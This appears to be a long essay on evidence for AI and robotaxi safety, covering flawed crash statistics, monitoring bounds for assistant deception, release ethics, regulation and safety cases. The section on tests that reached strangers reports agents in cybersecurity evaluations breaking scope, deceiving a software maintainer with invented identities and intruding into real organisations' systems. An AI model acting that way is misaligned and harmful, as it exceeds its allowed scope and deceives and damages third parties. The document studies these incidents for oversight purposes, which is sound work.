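Robotaxis mostly replace taxis, so it makes sense to compare them with professional drivers. In July 2026, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a report, written with researchers at Hunter College, suggesting that robotaxis might cause serious crashes more often than the city's professional drivers. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, explains that the report put Waymo's rate of such crashes at 1.5 times the drivers' rate. Waymo had three such crashes nationwide, while New York's for-hire fleet had 16 over a much greater distance.

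The counts were too small to support the claim, and the report's own confidence intervals overlapped. City Journal also found a sign that the two counts measured different things. Across all New York vehicles, about one in 13 crashes with death or serious injury was fatal, but for the for-hire fleet it was 15 of 16, which is implausibly high. The taxi regulator seems to count an injury as serious only if it threatens life or causes lasting disability, while the citywide count includes concussions and fractures.

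The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. The retraction also covers a finding in Waymo's favour, that its cars had about a third as many injury crashes per mile as the for-hire fleet. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" and still asks for a comparison with professional drivers, but nobody has yet produced a sound one.

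### What claim does a driving record support?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make the mistake of ranking systems with data that regulators collected to spot problems. California, for instance, had companies report each time a test car's automation disengaged. One company may test on quiet roads and another in city traffic, so the company with fewer disengagements may not have the safer car. Federal crash reports have a similar weakness, since a company that drives more will report more crashes. Studies that divide crashes by miles are stronger, but their conclusions apply only to the conditions they matched.

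Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state what evidence a claim needs before they interpret any records. The table applies their main requirements to Waymo and to an assistant whose developer says it rarely deceives people.

| Requirement | Waymo's injury crashes | An assistant's deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The count matches the claim | Injuries are part of what people mean by safety | Flags may include honest mistakes |
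| A known denominator | Waymo publishes its miles | Developers rarely publish full totals |
| Stated conditions | Surface streets in five areas | Prompts, tools and users vary |
| Known detection | Sensors, police and injured people | A model that the developer chose |
| Outside checks | Anyone can recount the crash reports | Outsiders can't read the logs |

Lin and colleagues don't test their proposal or say how close a match has to be, and the San Francisco benchmarks show that careful researchers can make quite different choices. They are right, though, that a company has to plan for this before release, because it cannot recover a denominator it never recorded. They also point out that the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result, a tension the contract cannot remove. IIHS, for example, is independent of Waymo but had to rely on Waymo's own mileage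 figures.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes a particular failure. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The case showed that a deployed chatbot could invent a policy and that a customer could lose money by believing it. We can't estimate from the case how often this happened, because nobody published how many passengers had asked the same question or what the chatbot told them.

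The number of failure reports depends partly on how many people use the system, how many notice a failure, how many report it and what the rules require. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, so one collision could appear twice. In June 2025 the American road safety regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had improved. A rise in reports about an AI assistant may mean only that more people are using it, or that a newspaper has told people where to complain.

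### "We have never seen it do that"

Developers sometimes argue that a behaviour is not a real risk because nobody has seen it in deployment. The strength of this argument depends on how many conversations were checked and how reliably the check detects the behaviour. If a monitor checks *n* conversations, catches a share *s* of real cases and finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(*ns*) on the behaviour's rate. Suppose an assistant has held ten million conversations, and its developer checked a random 1% of them with a monitor that catches half of all deceptions and found none. The bound is then 1 in about 17,000, which would allow about 600 deceptions among the ten million conversations. If the monitor cannot recognise the behaviour, *s* is zero and there is no bound.

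The conversations also have to resemble future ones. If the assistant gained a new ability last week, a year of earlier logs with no recorded harm adds nothing to *n* for harms that depend on that ability.

Whoever holds the logs may also have an interest in what gets reported. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which hit her and then dragged her. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company $1.5 million. A company can also mislead without concealing anything, by never building a monitor for a behaviour it would rather not find. A report that nobody has seen a behaviour should therefore include the number of conversations examined, the monitor's measured sensitivity and the dates.

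### What biased records can still prove

Missing cases matter much less when someone uses the records to refute a claim. Suppose a developer advertises fewer than 1 deception in 10,000 conversations, but its staff review complaints from a period with ten million conversations and confirm 2,000 deceptions. The rate was at least 1 in 5,000. Deceptions that users didn't notice or report can only make the true rate higher, so the claim is false for that period however biased the complaints are. This refutation requires only confirmed cases and a total number of conversations that the developer has not understated.

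Records can also reveal a failure that nobody was tracking. In the autumn of 2025, cameras that the Austin school district had installed on its buses to catch human drivers recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses at least 19 times. The district said that several of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall in December. Crash statistics could not have revealed the fault, because the cars had not hit anyone.

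## When may a system be released in order to learn how it behaves?

Records of use can reveal a fault that no tester thought of, but only after the fault has affected somebody. A developer that releases a system partly to find out how it behaves is therefore experimenting on its users, and sometimes on people who have never heard of the product. Doctors and engineers have argued for decades about when such experiments are acceptable, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI.

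### What only use can teach

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental while people have little experience operating it. A technology can be experimental in one respect and not in others. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but nobody has stored the waste for the thousands of years it will stay dangerous. Similarly, a chat assistant may be familiar as a writing aid but experimental as a source of medical advice.

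In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem with such technologies, the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on predicting the effects earlier. Van de Poel doubts that prediction can remove the surprises, and warns that it can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. He instead develops an approach in which people introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust it. He traces this approach to Dewey, Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

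Some effects of AI appear only when people use it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did better than the control group while they had it, but worse after the researchers took it away. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this loss. Grading GPT-4's answers could not have revealed the loss, because it was in what the students learned. An ordinary release might also have hidden it, since teachers would have seen better homework and had no control group.

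### Consent and harm that cannot be undone

Each person in a drug trial can refuse the drug. Van de Poel points out that this protection does not transfer easily to technologies whose risks people share. If everyone who lives near a chemical plant had to consent to it, each neighbour would have a veto, however large the benefit to the others. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a group representing those affected could consent for them. But if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still consent. Nobody can fully inform the group either, because some of the risks are unknown.

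Users of a chat product usually agree to terms of service that few of them read. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether other people's emotions affected theirs. When the researchers published the results in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked the users for consent to the experiment. A company can avoid such anger by giving everyone the new version without a comparison, but its users are no safer and it learns less. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection seems a poor guide for AI, because if a company may release an update to all its users, giving it to a random half exposes fewer people to the same risk.

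A release may also be hard to reverse. A developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights other people have downloaded. Even when the developer can withdraw a model, users may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but after complaints it restored the old model to paying users within days. Withdrawing a system also does not undo the harm it has already caused people.

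### Honest disagreement among experts

A doctor who enters a patient in a randomised trial agrees to have the treatment assigned at random, although she owes the patient the best care she can give. Many ethicists held that she may do this only if she has no preference between the treatments. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this condition theoretical equipoise and argued that it would make trials almost impossible. It requires the evidence for the two treatments to balance exactly, so a hunch or the first pair of results can upset the balance.

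Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. An individual doctor may have a strong preference, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues hold the opposite view. A trial is then ethical under two conditions:

1. Clinical equipoise exists when the trial starts.
2. If the trial succeeds, its results can reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement.

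Investigators should stop a trial when they believe no open-minded expert who knew the results would still favour the treatment that is doing worse. Patients may always refuse to take part, for instance because they trust their own doctor's judgement more than the profession's.

A hospital might want to know whether a chat assistant helps patients decide how urgently they need care. The Oxford trial found no significant benefit from 2024 models, but experts can reasonably disagree about newer ones, so a trial comparing a newer assistant with patients' usual sources would probably meet the first condition. To meet the second, the trial would have to measure whether patients sought the right care, because user ratings would not settle the dispute. If the hospital also closed its telephone line, so that patients with chest pain could ask only the assistant, probably no competent doctor would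 defend that arm of the trial.

The test works less well for an autonomous agent. Suppose the hospital compares an agent that rearranges appointments with the clerks who do this now. Experts may honestly disagree about which is better for the patients. But if the agent can also send emails and use the internet, it can harm people outside the trial, and equipoise between the agent and the clerks does not protect them. It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Freedman could rely on a licensed profession with shared standards, but many of the people who know a new model best work for the company selling it.

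Equipoise can also be too strict. Many programmers in METR's second productivity trial were sure they worked faster with AI, yet agreed, for pay, to do some tasks without it. Few people would call that unethical, since the programmers risked only some time. In the debate *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017), three ethicists defend equipoise because it lets patients join a trial without worrying that they will be worse off. Their opponents, Annette Rid and Franklin Miller, reply that research does not have to follow the norms of clinical care. Rid and Miller's view seems more sensible for AI trials with small risks and willing adults, but Freedman's conditions are a reasonable minimum where patients might go without effective treatment.

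### Sixteen conditions for an experiment on society

Van de Poel wanted principles that would also cover people outside a study. He examined three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and sorted their articles under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He then reworked the principles into sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology. The table applies eight of these conditions to the hospital's two systems.

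| Condition | Chat assistant for patients | Agent with email and internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Replay questions from the telephone line | Run it in a copy of the hospital's systems |
| Be able and willing to stop | Switch it off and send patients to nurses | Also cancel whatever it has begun |
| Contain the risks | Exclude emergencies and drug doses | Block every system it does not need |
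| Scale up deliberately | Start with one clinic | Start with drafts that clerks approve |
| Avoid undermining resilience | Keep the nurses | Keep clerks who can do the work |
| Inform the people affected | Tell patients before they start | Recipients of its emails may not know |
| Let people withdraw | Offer a nurse instead | Outsiders cannot withdraw |
| Reverse or compensate harm | Call patients who got bad advice | Restore bookings; some losses remain |

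The assistant can meet all eight fairly easily if the clinic is careful. The agent can meet them only if the hospital keeps it away from outsiders, because people who don't know about an experiment can't leave it.

Another condition replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. A regulator acting under a law would qualify, but a company's ethics board would not. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, van de Poel adds conditions that protect vulnerable people and require a fair distribution of risks and benefits. He requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, because nobody knows the benefits and risks of an experimental technology well enough to weigh them against each other as drug regulators do.

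Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and expects people to revise the list as they gain experience. This makes the framework flexible but gives a regulator little help when a developer meets twelve conditions and argues that it has good reasons to ignore the other four. Failing to inform anyone is surely worse when the harm is permanent, but the framework has no ranking that reflects this.

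### Tests that reached strangers

Several tests in 2026 affected people who had no part in them, although developers usually regard testing before release as the safe stage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July. Staff had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press a volunteer who maintained a public software project to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

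AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and says the agents never tried to break out of the test environment. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July through general network monitoring. Once alerted, they stopped everything within about an hour.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible without going out of scope. The incident shows that such behaviour can occur, but the 21% figure is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, where the filters are on.

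Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The prompts described everything the models could reach as a simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a closed test and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

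The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the targets as real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents in three different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

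These cases complicate the advice to make tests harder to recognise. Testers make simulations look real to get natural behaviour, but a model that has seen many realistic simulations may mistake a real company for part of one. So the safety of a test must not depend on whether the model knows it is being tested. Before the first run, testers should check the environment's limits themselves and assume that the model may try to get past them. They should also say in the prompt which systems are in scope, confirm that the task can be solved in the intended way, and have a person or an automated monitor watch each run and stop it if necessary. Anthropic and AISI both lacked such live monitoring and are adding it.

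An agent tested without internet access may fail because it lacks a tool that an attacker would have. AISI plans to control which parts of the internet agents can reach, and to require a positive reason for granting access. Testers could also record the websites a task needs and give the agent copies. This would make the test less realistic, but the volunteer whom the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in one.

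### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has specific rules for real-world testing of systems intended for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. A provider that wants to test such a system before putting it on the market needs a plan approved by the national authority, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason, with an exception for some police uses. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

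These rules contain much of what van de Poel asks for, but they have two gaps. They require consent only from people who take part in the test, and a stranger who receives an agent's email may not count as a participant. They also apply only to tests, so they do not require a company that simply releases a general chat assistant to 1% of its customers to get their consent.

Once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties are not yet fully in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

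California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to release a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It does not require them to obtain permission or run any particular test. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Because California's definition of losing control of a model requires death or injury, a company might not have to report a test in which its model broke into another firm's systems without hurting anyone.

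*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that American federal agencies buying high-impact AI must test it before deployment in conditions that reflect real use, have an independent reviewer check the impact assessment, and keep monitoring afterwards. Private buyers have no such duties. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding it to conduct any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. They argue for pilots and randomised trials in proportion to the risk, and think existing American law already gives agencies the authority to require them.

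Britain's medicines regulator runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and officials try out ways of assessing medical AI under supervision. Its projects have included work on detecting invented content in generated text and on noticing when a product's performance declines in hospitals. Studying the second problem fully requires data from products in use. In 2026 a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare supported staged authorisation, which allows limited use of a product first and extends the permission as evidence accumulates.

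The case for gradual release supports authorising AI systems in stages, provided that each stage can be reversed. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate endpoint, and required a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while its manufacturer contested the withdrawal. An authority that approves AI in stages should therefore decide in advance which results will end a stage and who can stop it without the company's agreement.

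### Combining the evidence

No single test covers everything that matters to a release decision, so someone has to combine the results. In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the hospital's appointment agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause a patient to miss urgent care. The smaller claims could be that the agent cannot change urgent appointments, that a monitor detects wrong changes to other appointments, and that staff can reverse those changes within a day. The hospital can check the agent's permissions directly, plant wrong changes to test the monitor, and hold a drill to test the staff.

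In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several types of argument that a developer may make for a system's safety, including that the system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not cause the harm even if it could. The first argument can rely heavily on offline tests, but those tests no longer support it once the model becomes more capable. The third is the hardest to support, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then.

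Putting the argument in this form shows how doubts add up. If the main claim needs three smaller claims to be true and reviewers are 95% confident of each, their confidence that all three are true may be as low as 85%. Backup safeguards can help, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 1 attack in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if the same attacks get past both.

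A safety case can also just confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. An AI developer writing its own case before a planned launch faces a similar temptation to assume its system is safe, so the reviewer should be someone who would lose nothing by rejecting the case.

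Mukundan and colleagues propose a related document, the Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. It focuses more on whether a system's output means what an institution says it means than on whether the system is safe. For example, an employer might use a model that accurately predicts which workers will stay for a year, then reject applicants with low scores for lacking diligence. The score does not measure diligence, and the model's accuracy among people the employer hired does not show that it works for those the employer used to reject.

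The institution would have to say what it is claiming, whether its data support that meaning, what else could explain them, why they apply to these people, and what use they justify. It would also have to name who answers challenges and what would make it stop. An assessor could then reach one of four findings:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it.
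- If the claim is meaningful but poorly supported, the institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use or hold back.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

Whoever relies on the system bears the burden of proof, so a job applicant does not have to prove that she is diligent. The developer supplies evidence about what the system can do, but the hospital or employer must show that this evidence applies to its own patients or applicants.

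Mukundan and colleagues would also let a regulator authorise a controlled study in which nobody may act on the disputed output. The employer could record the model's scores for a year, hire without looking at them, and see afterwards what they had predicted. This is a good way to learn about systems that only make predictions, but it does not work for an assistant whose effects depend on people reading its answers. The proposal is untested, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed form gives no assurance by itself.

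### Who has to prove what?

If evidence is missing, either the developer waits or the public bears the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against requiring strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish, and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by demanding more proof that smoking was dangerous. Casper and colleagues therefore think regulation should first aim to uncover evidence, for example through registration, documentation and outside scrutiny.

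In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on basing rules on credible evidence. Like Casper and colleagues, they want governments to act to produce evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring more openness, monitoring harms afterwards and protecting outside researchers. The two groups differ mainly in what worries them. Casper and colleagues fear that a high standard of proof will become an excuse for doing nothing, while Bommasani and colleagues fear policies that rest on poor evidence.

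Recent cases support both concerns. The 2025 virology scores were poor evidence of how much models would help novices in the laboratory. But AISI says the kind of deception its agents attempted had been largely theoretical until recently. A government that required a documented case before asking for live monitoring of such tests would have had to wait until an agent targeted somebody.

There are also fair objections to putting the whole burden on developers. Delay harms people whom a good system would have helped. A large company can pay for a trial like the one in biology, but a small one may not be able to. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe in every use, so requiring such proof would amount to banning such assistants.

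The sensible compromise is to require the most evidence from whoever wants to do something irreversible. A developer that keeps control of its model, limits its use and can withdraw it quickly should have to show less in advance than one that gives up control. Similarly, a government should need less evidence to impose a duty to report incidents than a permanent ban, because the duty imposes little burden and a legislature can repeal it.

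### A release that can be undone and one that cannot

Suppose people use a developer's assistant in 10,000 conversations a day to understand official letters. The developer claims that the assistant deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and has a monitor that catches half of all deceptions. By the rule of three, the developer needs 60,000 conversations without a detected deception to support the claim, or six days of use. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, about six users will be deceived in that time. If the developer stops as soon as the monitor catches a deception, the average falls to about two.

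Learning from use whether a failure is rare enough harms roughly the same number of people however rare the failure is. For a rate 100 times lower, the developer would need 100 times as many conversations, so the expected number of deceptions at that rate would still be six. It may be acceptable for six people to misunderstand a letter if the developer can contact and correct them. Six deaths are not acceptable, so a developer cannot justify a release that risks deaths by saying that it will watch for them.

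The size of the release also matters. If the developer needs three days to withdraw the assistant after the first detected deception, about three more users will be deceived at 10,000 conversations a day, and about 3,000 at ten million a day.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't see it. The developer can't correct a mistake after release, so it has to gather almost all the evidence beforehand.

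| | Limited release of the letter assistant | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | Replays and a small pilot | Replays and a long period of hosted use |
| Misuse | A short red-team test | Skilled attackers who can retrain the model |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and a tested way to withdraw | Only those that survive retraining |
| Comparator | Reading the letter without help | Models that attackers can already get |
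| Reviewer | Someone outside the product team | Independent experts with full access |
| If evidence is missing | Start smaller | Wait |

If equally capable model weights are already public, publishing another set may add little risk. The developer then needs to show only that its model gives attackers no substantial further help.

The METR post about the biology trial proposed regular trials, which suit the first kind of release. If investigators held one every six months, a model released just after a trial had begun might wait six months for the next. With eight weeks of laboratory work and a month of analysis, its results would arrive about nine months after release. That delay is tolerable if the developer can still withdraw or restrict the model and has said in advance which result would make it do so. If the weights have been published, the developer can't withdraw them, so the results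 would come too late.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. During the hosted period, the developer would learn how ordinary customers use the model and which faults they find, but not what people can do with a version they have altered themselves. Skilled attackers would therefore still have to test the model before its weights are published.
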